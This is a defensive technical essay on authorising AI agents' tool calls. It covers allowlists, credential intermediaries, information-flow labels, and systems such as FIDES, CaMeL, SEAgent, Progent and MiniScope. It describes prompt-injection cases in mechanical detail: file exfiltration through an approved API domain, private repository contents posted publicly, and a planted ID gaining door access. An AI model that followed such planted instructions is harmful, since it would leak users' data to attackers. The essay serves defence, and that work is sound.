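The separate token is the best of these options, but it takes the most work. The blog mainly complains about that work, since each server's developer has to implement OAuth, and it doesn't show that forwarding is safe. Its complaint suggests that if forwarding is banned without an easy substitute, developers will choose a fixed credential. For a shared server, that may be worse than forwarding, which MCP prohibits, because the service can no longer apply the employee's own access limits. An intermediary can reduce this work by obtaining and storing the separate tokens for all the firm's servers.

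### The approved domain in Claude Cowork

Many intermediaries check only the destination of a request. By default, Claude Cowork allowed outgoing web traffic only to a list of approved domains, to prevent hidden instructions from making the assistant send the user's files to a stranger. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reports that the security firm PromptArmor found a way around the list.

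The list had to include api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's API, because Cowork needs it to function. The API also stores files for any customer with a key. In the case Anthropic describes, a malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to that account.

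Cowork's proxy checked the request's destination and correctly found the domain on the list, but it didn't check which function the request used or whose account the key belonged to. Keeping the user's credentials out of the virtual machine didn't help either, because the attacker supplied a credential instead of stealing one.

Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, which intercepts and reads requests to Anthropic's API. It passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine for the session, so it rejects requests that use a key from a document. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The proxy has to run on the user's side, where the session's token is available to check against, because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's request.

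The fix ties each request to an account, so files can no longer reach a stranger's account this way. Anthropic could make this fix because it both issues the tokens and runs the service. A firm that approves another company's domain can get a similar result if its intermediary removes any credential the assistant sends and adds the firm's own. An intermediary that adds a credential only when none is present would still let a stranger's credential through, as Cowork did.

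### What an allowlist entry grants

Anthropic had thought of its list as a filter on destinations. It now describes an entry as a "capability grant", because approving a domain approves every function that anyone can reach through it, including functions nobody had in mind. For the firm's document service, the possible entries run from very broad to fairly narrow:

| What the intermediary permits | What the assistant can do |
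|---|---|
| documents.example | use any function, with any account |
| Reading /invoices/ at documents.example | read invoices in any account whose credential it has |
| The same, with the firm's credential only | read the firm's 300 invoices |
| The same, for 14 listed numbers | read Arden Paper's invoices |

The first row is what most people mean by an allowlisted domain, and the access it grants can grow without anyone editing the list. If the service adds public sharing links next month, the assistant can create them. Anthropic similarly observes that a remote tool's behaviour can change after a firm has approved it.

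Thakker says that most allowlists fail at package installation. A programming assistant needs to download published code, so the public registries end up on the list, along with everything anyone has uploaded to them. He recommends an internal copy of the registry, which also lets the firm hold back releases that nobody has reviewed. He is less hopeful about ordinary web requests, because even an assistant restricted to reading pages can send data out in the addresses it requests. The narrower entries help, since a rule that accepts only "/invoices/" followed by one of 14 numbers leaves almost no room for extra text.

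Such limits also matter when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an Anthropic exercise in February 2026, Claude followed such an instruction and sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

### The intermediary as a target

An intermediary holds credentials that would otherwise be scattered among many agents, so one successful attack on it could expose them all. It can also become a confused deputy. If it adds the firm's credential to any request it receives, an assistant misled by a supplier's hidden text can act on the supplier's behalf without stealing the credential. Thakker, who recommends intermediaries, accepts this objection and says that a proxy concentrates an agent's authority without removing it.

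Model Context Protocol's guidance describes a confused deputy of this kind that involves no mistake by a model. An MCP server can act as a proxy for many client programs while using one fixed identity with an outside service. When a user first connects, the outside service asks for her consent and stores the answer in her browser. If an attacker's program later uses the same proxy, the service doesn't ask again, because the stored consent applies to the proxy's identity rather than to each program. A link she clicks can then give the attacker access to her account. The maintainers therefore require the proxy to ask for consent itself, separately for each program, before it contacts the outside service. Its consent page must name the program and the access requested, and the proxy may return the result only to the exact address that the program registered.

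In reply to the general objection, Thakker recommends treating the intermediary like any other powerful program. It needs a separate identity for each agent, only the privileges its work requires, and its own list of destinations. If it uses a single credential for all agents, the service's logs can't show which agent made a request. These measures address the confused deputy problem fairly well, because an intermediary that can identify the agent, the user and the permitted operations has a basis for refusing a request, which it would lack if it only added credentials.

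They do less about the concentration itself. The better argument for an intermediary is that without one, each assistant would hold its own keys while also reading invoices, emails and web pages written by strangers. An intermediary can run fixed rules and ignore any instructions in the text it carries. That advantage weakens if the same program also uses a model to inspect replies, so the firm should keep the inspecting model separate from the part that stores credentials.

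The comparison holds only if the intermediary's code is sound, and the failure of the allowlist proxy that Anthropic wrote for Cowork is a reason for caution. A firm can limit the damage from such a failure by running separate intermediaries, such as one for documents and one for payroll, each with credentials for only its own service. An attacker who took over the document intermediary could then read the documents but would have no credentials for payroll.

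## Permitted operations in combination

An intermediary, such as a path check or a mapping layer, usually evaluates one request at a time. Suppose Arden Paper emails the firm to ask which of its invoices are still unpaid, and an employee tells the assistant to reply. The assistant has to read incoming mail, find the amounts in the invoices and the payment dates in the contracts, and send mail. The mailbox also holds an email from a stranger, with a hidden instruction to send him every paper supplier's invoices. If the assistant follows this prompt injection, it reads invoices and sends an email, and the firm's checks allow both.

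As an argument, the problem has three premises:

1. The task needs every permission the assistant has, so least privilege gives no reason to withdraw any of them.
2. Each check looks at a single call: who makes it, which tool it uses and which object it names.
3. The leak consists of a read and a send, and each falls within the assistant's permissions.

The checks can therefore apply their rules correctly to every call and still let the invoices out. To prevent this, the firm can define permissions more finely, so that the assistant may read only Arden Paper's invoices and write only to Arden Paper, or it can make the checks take account of what the assistant has already read. Finer permissions are simpler to enforce, but they leave some leaks possible.

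### Six flows from four tools

The possible leaks form a graph, with an arrow from each source the assistant can read to each destination it can write to. Here the assistant has three sources. The mail tool gives it two destinations that matter, Arden Paper and everyone else:

| Source | Email to Arden Paper | Email to anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | the reply the task needs | reveals what the firm buys and pays |
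| Incoming mail | may reveal a competitor's offer | exposes the firm's correspondence |
| Contracts | may reveal competitors' terms | exposes the firm's agreements |

The task needs only one of these six flows. In general, *m* sources and *n* destinations give *m* × *n* flows, but an administrator approves only *m* + *n* items. With ten sources and five destinations, she approves 15 items, which together permit 50 flows. Approving an eleventh source permits five more flows.

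Shortening the list of tools doesn't remove the other five flows in the table, because the assistant needs all four tools to do the job, and those four allow all six flows. A host that offers 30 tools should still hide the 26 that this task doesn't use, because they would add more flows.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested Tool Filter, a defence that asks the model at the start of each task to discard the tools it won't need. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data it reads. Tool Filter reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 to 20, but an attack that uses only the tools the task needs can still succeed.

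Restricting the arguments removes more combinations. If the server accepts only the address listed for Arden Paper in the firm's supplier register, the right-hand column of the table disappears. Issuing handles only for Arden Paper's 14 invoices keeps other suppliers' invoices out of the first row. The assistant could still paste another supplier's email into its reply. If its access to contracts is as broad as its access to mail, it could also paste in a competitor's contract.

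### Private data, untrusted content and outside communication

A well-known rule of thumb avoids the need to draw the whole graph: no single agent should have access to private data, read text that may contain malicious instructions, and be able to send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. His example is GitHub's official MCP server. Researchers Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed that an instruction in a public issue (a post reporting a problem with a project) could make an assistant disclose private information about its user.

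The rule is attractive because it doesn't depend on how well the model resists prompt injection. A stranger's instructions can't make the agent leak private data if the agent has no access to that data or no way to communicate with outsiders.

Replying to Arden Paper, however, requires all three. The assistant has nothing to report without the invoices, and if it cannot read the mail, the employee has to read the question and rephrase it herself. If it cannot send mail, it can still draft a reply for her to check and send. That is probably the best choice for a few emails a day, but with 80 suppliers she would soon approve drafts out of habit, as people do with permission prompts.

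The firm could instead give the mail to one assistant and the invoices and the sending tool to another. This doesn't help if the first can pass arbitrary text to the second. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the danger in a simulated home, where a web-search agent had no access to the door lock but could send messages to the agent that controlled it. When the search agent asked the lock agent to unlock the door, the lock agent complied. The request could come from a malicious search agent or from an honest one that had read a web page containing planted instructions.

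The division works better if the mail assistant can pass on only a supplier's number and a request type from a short list, such as "statement of unpaid invoices". The second assistant then looks up the supplier's address in the register. At worst, a stranger's email could cause Arden Paper to receive an accurate statement it hadn't asked for. However, the firm loses flexibility. If Arden Paper asks why the firm paid invoice 417 late, the list may have no entry for that question, and then a person has to answer.

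The three-part rule also treats all private data alike. Invoice 417 is private, but Arden Paper wrote it and can safely receive it back. The rule addresses only leaks, so an assistant with no way to contact outsiders could still follow instructions in an email to approve a fraudulent invoice.

### Labels on data

Information-flow control makes these distinctions by labeling data and allowing or blocking each call based on the labels of its arguments. Costa and colleagues use a confidentiality label, which lists who may read the data, and an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted. When a program combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result, and the result is untrusted if either piece is.

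In the firm's case, with a second supplier called Birch Paper, the labels might look like this:

| Data | Who may read it | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and status of invoice 417 | firm, Arden Paper | trusted |
| Amount and status of Birch Paper's invoice 503 | firm, Birch Paper | trusted |
| Stranger's email | firm, stranger | untrusted |
| Text based on both invoices | firm | trusted |
| Text based on invoice 417 and the email | firm | untrusted |

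A confidentiality policy allows the assistant to send data only if every recipient may read it. If *S* is the set of permitted readers and *R* the set of recipients, the condition is *R* ⊆ *S*. For text based on both invoices, *S* is {firm, Arden Paper} ∩ {firm, Birch Paper} = {firm}, so the assistant can't send it to Arden Paper. It can send Arden Paper the details of invoice 417 alone.

This policy doesn't prevent prompt injection. The stranger's email could still make the assistant send Arden Paper a misleading message, but the message couldn't include anything Arden Paper isn't allowed to read. To stop the email from triggering the message, the firm needs an integrity policy, which lets the assistant take a consequential action only if both the decision to act and the arguments come from trusted data. An integrity policy alone would still let an employee mistakenly tell the assistant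 to send confidential data outside, because her request counts as trusted. Together, the two policies block the stranger's instruction and the employee's mistake.

Labels are easy to track through ordinary code but hard to track through a language model, because nobody can reliably tell which part of the input produced which part of the output. The safe assumption is that everything the model has read affects everything it writes. Once the assistant has read the stranger's email, all its later output is untrusted, and the integrity policy blocks any email it tries to send, including the reply to Arden Paper.

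### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES to avoid this. When a tool returns data that would change the labels on the model's context, FIDES stores the data outside the context and shows the model only a variable, a name that stands for the data. If a user asks the model to forward three emails to a colleague, the model writes a call that sends the variable to that colleague. FIDES inserts the emails after the model has chosen the tool and the recipient, so the text of the emails can't affect either choice.

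To summarize the emails, FIDES passes them to an isolated model that has no tools, then stores the model's answer in another variable. An instruction hidden in the emails might still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but it couldn't redirect the summary to someone else.

Some tasks require the main model to use information from an email. Its reply to Arden Paper, for example, depends on whether the email really contains a request for a statement of unpaid invoices. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to "yes" or "no" and show the main model only that answer, so a malicious email could do no more than change it. If the firm's policy allows the assistant to act on one bit of untrusted information, the assistant can then fetch the invoices and write to the registered address.

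Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The completion figures are percentages of tasks in runs without attacks, and the last column is their unweighted average:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
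| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The policy checks stopped the attacks in both designs. Under these checks, FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent, but 34 points fewer than the unprotected agent. About 24 of those 34 points were lost before any policy applied, largely because GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary calls. A better model should recover some of that loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the same checks grew to 16 points.

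The loss from the checks themselves is harder to recover, because many of the refusals are correct under the policy. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The policy does not distinguish this from obeying a planted instruction, so it blocks the payment.

The zeros also depend on favourable labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted whenever at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels were based on knowing where attacks could arrive. A firm would have to label its data without that knowledge. Three attacks succeeded against FIDES with policy checks under AgentDojo's own scoring, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after inspection. They excluded attacks when the checks had blocked the harmful call, when the policy deliberately allowed the action, or when the attack only altered text, although an altered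 summary can still mislead its reader.

FIDES also does not block indirect leaks. If the agent emails a supplier only when the firm has an overdue invoice, someone who sees that an email was sent learns about the debt without reading the email. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such leaks because doing so would prevent the agent from taking most outside actions after it had read anything confidential.

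### CaMeL

CaMeL, another design from 2025, also separates planning from reading. As Ji and colleagues describe it, a privileged model plans the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, and a quarantined model processes any text the tools return. An email can't add a step to the plan because CaMeL makes the plan before it opens the email.

However, the plan may leave an argument to be filled in from data read while it runs. Ji and colleagues tested a request from a homeowner to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access, but an attacker's text in the message supplied a different ID, and CaMeL gave the attacker access. This single scenario shows a weakness but does not measure how often attacks on CaMeL succeed.

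A policy that accepted only trusted arguments would have blocked both the attacker's ID and the daughter's, since they came from the same message. The homeowner had asked the assistant to base a security decision on untrusted text, and no label could show which ID was genuine. He would have had to confirm the ID himself or keep a list of family members. The firm avoids this problem by taking Arden Paper's address from its register, even when an email gives a new one.

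### SEAgent

Ji and colleagues' own framework, SEAgent, published in January 2026, labels tools instead of individual pieces of data. It applies mandatory access control, in which central rules govern every program whatever its own settings permit. The labels describe what each tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether the results are private and trustworthy.

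SEAgent builds a graph of the information passing between users, agents, tools and databases as the agents work. Before each tool call, it checks the graph for forbidden paths. One rule denies any path from a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data to the tool "send_email", however many agents lie between them. Another blocks any path from unfiltered outside content to a write or execute operation of moderate or high sensitivity. Because the rules cover whole paths, they also apply when a search agent asks another agent to unlock a door.

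SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39% for an unprotected agent to 0%. On InjecAgent, a second benchmark of hidden instructions, the unprotected agent's rate ranged from 7% to 80% depending on the attack, and SEAgent's was always 0%.

Ji and colleagues measured ordinary task performance on different benchmarks, however. On API-Bank, a set of 214 tool-use tasks, they compared the share of correct tool calls:

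| Tools in the task | Unprotected agent | SEAgent | Legitimate tasks SEAgent blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 74.7% | 0% |
| Two | 79.3% | 71.3% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 5.1% |

These results suggest that SEAgent lowers completion rates only slightly on routine tasks. They don't establish how much it would lower them on AgentDojo, where the checks in Costa and colleagues' experiment more than halved the ordinary agent's completion rate. A framework that refused every consequential call would also have a 0% attack success rate. Ji and colleagues ran a further test with several agents, but without labels or policies, so its completion rates don't measure the policies' effect.

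The rules look too coarse for the reply to Arden Paper. To reply, the assistant has to read outside mail and then send a message, and the rule on unfiltered content forbids this if the firm rates sending mail as moderately sensitive. SEAgent's rules can match arguments, so the firm could add an exception for Arden Paper's address. But SEAgent records which tools the assistant has used, not which data went into the message, so the exception would apply to any email to that address, including one that contained a competitor's contract.

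SEAgent also allows any call that no rule forbids, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. Its protection therefore depends on someone having anticipated each dangerous path and labelled the tools correctly. It blocked two legitimate tasks on API-Bank, both of which used Wikipedia, which was labelled untrusted. Ji and colleagues suggest relabelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would prevent the two refusals, but it would also let an attacker's text through, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

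### Public and private repositories on GitHub

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets developers write plain-English instructions for an AI agent that runs automatically when something happens in a repository. Levi's *GitLost*, a July 2026 report for Noma Security, describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. It could read the issue, post a comment on it, and read the organisation's other repositories, public and private. Each permission is reasonable for an agent that answers questions about related projects, but together they form Willison's combination.

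Levi opened an issue in a public test repository that looked like an ordinary business request. The agent followed instructions hidden in the issue, read a file in a private repository and posted the contents as a public comment. GitHub's guardrails against this failed after Levi tried different wordings. Noma sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in such findings, but it published records of its test runs that others can check.

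The design already separated reading from writing, as the Agentic AI Foundation recommends. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published four months before Levi's report, lists staging and vetting all writes among its four security principles. A further job scans an agent's proposed changes for threats before they take effect, according to Rojas's *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (2026). These measures limit what an agent can damage, but they protect secrets less well, because the workflow is meant to post comments and the scan has to detect that a comment's text came from a private repository.

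IT Magazine's *GitLost* reports that Noma recommends restricting agents' permissions to the minimum and limiting what they may post publicly, especially in reply to issues. Noma also advises against treating users' text as trusted commands and suggests keeping it separate from the agent's instructions.

GitHub uses labels for part of this. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from the company's research group, GitHub Next, describes a filter that rates each issue or comment by its author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it. The agent never sees content below a chosen level. According to GitHub's documentation, the default level for public repositories is "approved", which admits text from owners, members and collaborators but not from strangers. If the filter covers the issue that starts the workflow, this default should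 block an attack like Levi's. But an agent that sorts bug reports from the public has to read what strangers write, so its developers need to lower the level.

A confidentiality label would help in that case. Under the general rules that GitHub Next describes, an agent that reads a private repository takes on that repository's tag and may then write only to places with the same tag. A public issue doesn't have it, so the system would refuse the comment however the attacker worded the request. GitHub Next says the product tracks these tags but doesn't yet enforce them, so its filter can't prevent leaks between repositories. GitHub Next's page is undated, and the product has changed since its preview. Rojas, citing other coverage, reports that the general release of 28 October 2026 added enclaves designed to prevent such leaks.

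Developers can already limit the agent to named repositories. According to the documentation, it may by default read every repository its token can access. An agent that answers public issues could have access to only the public repository, and a separate workflow that ignores strangers' text could work across the private ones. But some customers want the wider access. In GitHub's June announcement (2026), an executive at the car retailer Carvana praises the product for handling changes that span several repositories. A workflow that made such changes in response to public bug reports would again need access to private data, strangers' text and a way to publish its answer.

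## Choosing the permissions for a task

A developer who limits an agent to named repositories, or an assistant to named invoices, first has to work out which ones the task requires. Two measures show how well the choice fits. Let *N* be the set of permissions the task needs and *G* the set it gets:

- Over-privilege is |*G* \ *N*| / |*G*|, the share of granted permissions that the task doesn't need.
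- False denial is |*N* \ *G*| / |*N*|, the share of needed permissions that nobody granted.

The bars mean the number of members in a set, and *G* \ *N* is everything in *G* that is not in *N*. Under least privilege, *G* = *N*, so both measures are zero.

To list Arden Paper's unpaid invoices, the assistant needs permission to read 14 files:

| Interface | Files granted | Over-privilege | False denial |
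|---|---|---|---|
| A: shell | 12,000 | 11,986 / 12,000 = 99.9% | 0% |
| B: paths in /srv/finance | 2,000 | 1,986 / 2,000 = 99.3% | 0% |
| C: invoice objects | 300 | 286 / 300 = 95.3% | 0% |
| D: 14 handles | 14 | 0 / 14 = 0% | 0% |
| D, after a lookup that missed two invoices | 12 | 0 / 12 = 0% | 2 / 14 = 14.3% |

Neither measure is very useful on its own. Interface A never blocks a file the task needs, but it grants more access than the task requires. An interface that offered only one of the 14 invoices would have no over-privilege, yet it would block the other 13 that the task needs.

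Large differences in access can also look small as percentages. From A to C, over-privilege falls by less than five percentage points, but the number of unneeded files falls from 11,986 to 286. The table also counts only permission to read. If the shell can read, change and delete files, and each operation on each file counts as one permission, A grants 36,000 permissions. Its over-privilege rises only to 99.96%, even though the assistant can also destroy the firm's records.

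A count also treats all files as equally important. Suppose a faulty lookup gives the assistant the 14 invoices and one payroll file. Over-privilege is 1/15, or 6.7%, far below C's 95.3%. But if the firm considers one leaked payroll file as bad as a thousand leaked invoices, it can give a payroll file a weight of 1,000 and an invoice a weight of 1. The weighted figure for the faulty lookup is then 1,000/1,014, or 98.6%, which is worse than C's unchanged 95.3%. Weights are a matter of judgement, and two administrators would probably choose different ones, but giving every file the same weight is also a judgement.

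A task may also have more than one minimal set of permissions *N*. The assistant could find the unpaid invoices by reading the 14 files or by reading Arden Paper's page in the payments ledger. Each set is sufficient, neither contains the other, and removing anything from either would stop the task. A rule such as "choose the narrower permission" can't decide between them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studies this problem by measuring how often one scope implies another in published permission tables. When neither scope implies the other, as with the files and the ledger, somebody has to weigh the two options.

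### Where access can be narrowed

A firm can restrict an assistant at several points between the list of tools and the reply:

| What the firm restricts | Example | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools the model sees | "get_invoice" is on the list, "approve_invoice" is not | calling an unlisted tool, unless the server refuses |
| Which tools it may call now | "send_email" works only after the employee confirms the recipient | any arguments, once the tool works |
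| Which arguments it may use | the recipient must be Arden Paper's registered address | any content in the email |
| Which objects it may reach | only the 14 invoices | reading everything in them |
| How much comes back | amount, date and status only | misusing those three fields |

A permission rule can apply to a tool call's arguments, which are the text the model wrote, or to the objects that text refers to. These are easy to confuse, but they differ whenever a path such as /srv/finance/latest.pdf is a link to another file.

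Many developers limit only which tools an agent can use. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building agents, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools to offer, but the paper reports that by default they don't check again whether a particular call, with its actual arguments, is permitted. An assistant that needs "send_email" to answer one supplier can therefore email anyone.

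### Who sets the policy, and when

A tool's developer can't foresee each firm's tasks, so permissions chosen at installation tend to cover everything the tool might be used for. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 published skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. It found that 6,590 of them (9.6%) could take actions beyond the user's current task.

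An administrator knows the firm's rules and can set limits for each role, such as no payroll access for the invoice assistant, but doesn't see individual requests. The employee making a request may not know which scope or tool it needs, and soon tires of being asked. A model can read the request and every tool's description and write a detailed policy in seconds, but it is also the component that an attacker can most easily mislead.

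Even without an attacker, a model's choices are a poor guide to which permissions a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents often pick a tool with higher privileges when a weaker one would do, and that safety training doesn't reliably correct this. A policy copied from the model's choices would therefore grant privileges the task doesn't need.

These sources of authority can limit one another. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes setting permissions using a ceiling for the agent's role, a classifier that estimates what the current task needs, and a list of forbidden combinations. For the invoice assistant, the ceiling would exclude payroll, the classifier would exclude approvals, and the list might forbid reading contracts and writing to outsiders in the same task. The ceiling limits the harm a classifier mistake can do. Surapani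 and colleagues similarly describe a sound chain of delegation as one in which authority may shrink but never grow at each step from the user to the tool.

When permissions are set matters as much as who sets them. To answer Arden Paper's email, the assistant reads the mail, reads the invoices and sends a reply. Permissions set at installation cover all three steps permanently. Permissions set for the task cover them until it ends, so the assistant can already send mail while it reads the stranger's message. With permissions set for each step, it can't send anything at that point. Setting permissions for each step removes the danger only if the host also withdraws each one after use. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising every call correctly from maintaining least privilege over a permission's whole life.

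### Needs that appear during the task

Per-task and per-step policies share the difficulty that nobody knows *N* in advance. Before the assistant searches, neither the employee nor the host can list the 14 invoice numbers.

Sometimes even the kind of tool a task needs is unknown at the start. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice. At first the agent seems to need only an email search. But in the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the agent also needs to read the inbox and post messages. One of those emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address.

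Alice's request and the attacker's both reach the agent as text in a tool's result, and both imply that the agent needs more permissions. If the model is allowed to rewrite its own policy after reading them, the attacker only has to get the model to treat forwarding as part of the task. The model would then add forwarding to the policy, and the policy check would approve the theft.

The host can avoid this by fixing the limit on the task's permissions before the model reads anything untrusted. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system that does this for programming agents. A model predicts what the task will need before it can see the project's files or any tool results. The host validates the prediction and uses it to set a limit for the whole task, and any helper agent receives its permissions from within that limit. Planted text arrives too late to raise the limit,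 but Alice's legitimate list does too, so an agent with a fixed limit would have to refuse the Slack summary or ask the user.

### Progent

Progent, from Shi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, lets the policy change during the task but treats additions differently from removals. A policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. For the invoice task, with only three of the 14 numbers shown, one rule could be:

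```
allow get_invoice
  when { number in [417, 421, 436] },
  fallback return "Outside this task"
```

A Progent rule can either allow or forbid a tool call. Its conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is in a list, match text patterns, and combine these tests with "and", "or" and "not". If a call is blocked, the rule's fallback determines whether Progent stops the agent, asks the user or returns a message.

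When the model calls "get_invoice", Progent collects the rules for that tool, puts the "forbid" rules first, and checks the call's arguments against each rule's conditions. The first rule whose conditions hold determines whether the call is allowed. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default, so it allows the call for invoice 417, which matches a rule, and blocks the one for invoice 418. The published procedure runs a rule's own fallback only when a "forbid" rule blocks a call, so here the model would receive a general refusal with advice to try other tools or arguments.

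In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the list of tools and the user's request, before any outside text arrives. After each tool call, a model checks whether the policy may need to change, without seeing the result of the call. A model reads the result and proposes a new policy only if that check finds that a change may be needed.

An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true at once, then compares the two policies. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. If *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), the new policy *P*′ allows nothing that the old policy *P* blocked, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds one. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the agent's permissions cannot expand without approval.

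In an invoice task, a search might return 14 invoice numbers. If the first policy allows "get_invoice" for any number, restricting it to those 14 narrows the policy and needs no approval. If the first policy allows only the search, adding the 14 invoices expands the policy, and somebody has to approve it. A broad first policy therefore leads to fewer interruptions. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of updates needed approval, but such a low figure could come from broad first policies as well as from accurate ones.

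They tested Progent on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o both as the agent and as the author of the policies:

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Refusing every expansion of permissions led to slightly fewer successful attacks than approving every one. Shi and colleagues also report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. Progent did better than all the baselines, which were Tool Filter, repeating the user's request after each tool call, marking off tool results with delimiters, and three programs that detect injected instructions. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks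 used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

The 1.0% comes from a setting in which nothing stopped an expansion, so it measures how well GPT-4o writes policies, with no help from the solver's guarantee. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user, which makes the result more impressive as a test of the policies. The 0% rests on the assumption that the reviewer knows enough to reject unrestricted payments and unfamiliar recipients.

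*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results could lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its restrictions. Requiring approval for expansions addresses this if someone reviews them properly. Narrowing the policy is also risky, though less so. Suppose the policy lets the assistant email any address, and a stranger's email claims to give a new address for Arden Paper, a supplier. A misled model could restrict the policy to the stranger's address. Progent would apply that change automatically because it adds no permissions, and the assistant could then email only the stranger and not the real supplier.

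Organisations can add generic policies that apply to every task. Progent checks these first and uses the task's own policy only if the generic ones neither allow nor forbid the call. On AgentDojo, the generic policy allowed read-only tools that looked harmless. If a firm put "get_invoice" in that group, the rule about the 14 invoices would never take effect, and the assistant could read all 300. A call the generic policy forbids stays forbidden, but a task policy can allow calls the generic policy leaves open. The combined policy can therefore allow more than the generic one does, contrary to what Shi and colleagues state.

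Progent also doesn't address attacks that stay within the task's permissions or that affect only the agent's text. Shi and colleagues left two AgentDojo attacks out of their tests because the attacks stayed within the task's permissions. Both tried to make the agent prefer one legitimate hotel to another.

### MiniScope

Progent depends on a model to determine which permissions a task needs. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025, also mostly at Berkeley) calculates them from the agent's plan and the services' own OAuth scopes.

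Each scope allows a set of methods, the individual operations a service offers. MiniScope places one scope below another in a hierarchy if the second allows everything the first does. Google Calendar's 17 scopes form a tree five levels high, and 24 of the service's 37 methods are allowed by scopes in more than one branch. Choosing the narrowest scope for each method separately may therefore not give the smallest total set of permissions.

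MiniScope treats the choice as an integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which each decision is a whole number. For each scope *v*, the variable *x*ᵥ is 1 if the agent gets the scope and 0 if not. The solver minimises

Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

subject to the condition that at least one chosen scope covers each call in the plan. The cost of a scope depends on how many methods it allows. If the user has already granted some scopes, the solver fixes their variables at 1 and looks for the cheapest addition.

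Suppose the assistant's plan calls "get_invoice" and "get_payment", and the firm's document service offers these scopes:

| Scope | Methods | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| invoices:read | get_invoice, search, list_suppliers | 3 |
| payments:read | get_payment, search, list_suppliers | 3 |
| ledger:read | get_invoice, get_payment, get_contract, list_contracts, get_budget | 5 |

The first two scopes have a combined score of 6, so the solver chooses "ledger:read", which has a lower score of 5. But the sum counts "search" and "list_suppliers" twice because both scopes include them, and together the two scopes allow only four different methods. "ledger:read" allows five and gives access to the firm's contracts. Zhu and colleagues let developers replace the scoring rule, so a firm could count shared methods once and give contracts a heavy weight.

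MiniScope then prompts the user to approve any scopes she hasn't already granted. She can approve them for one operation, for the session or permanently. MiniScope acts as an intermediary that checks each call and keeps her real credentials from the agent. If the agent changes its plan to follow an instruction in an email to delete messages, and the user has granted only read access, MiniScope prompts her for broader access, which she can refuse.

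Zhu and colleagues evaluated MiniScope on ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, using requests written by language models. They compared it with an unrestricted agent, an agent that needed permission for each method, and an agent that used a separate model to choose the scopes. They report that commercial models chose the same minimal scopes as MiniScope in 70–83% of cases, and open models in 20–34%. On requests that spanned several applications, GPT-5's scopes allowed 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's, and Qwen3's allowed 2.19 times as many.

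MiniScope added 1–6% to the agent's running time according to the paper's abstract, or 1–7% according to its introduction. For requests across several applications, the total time rose 6.5%, from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds. When a model was asked to choose the scopes, the total was 20.5 seconds and each request cost about $0.063 more. None of these times include waiting for the user's approval, which would usually take longer than the calculation.

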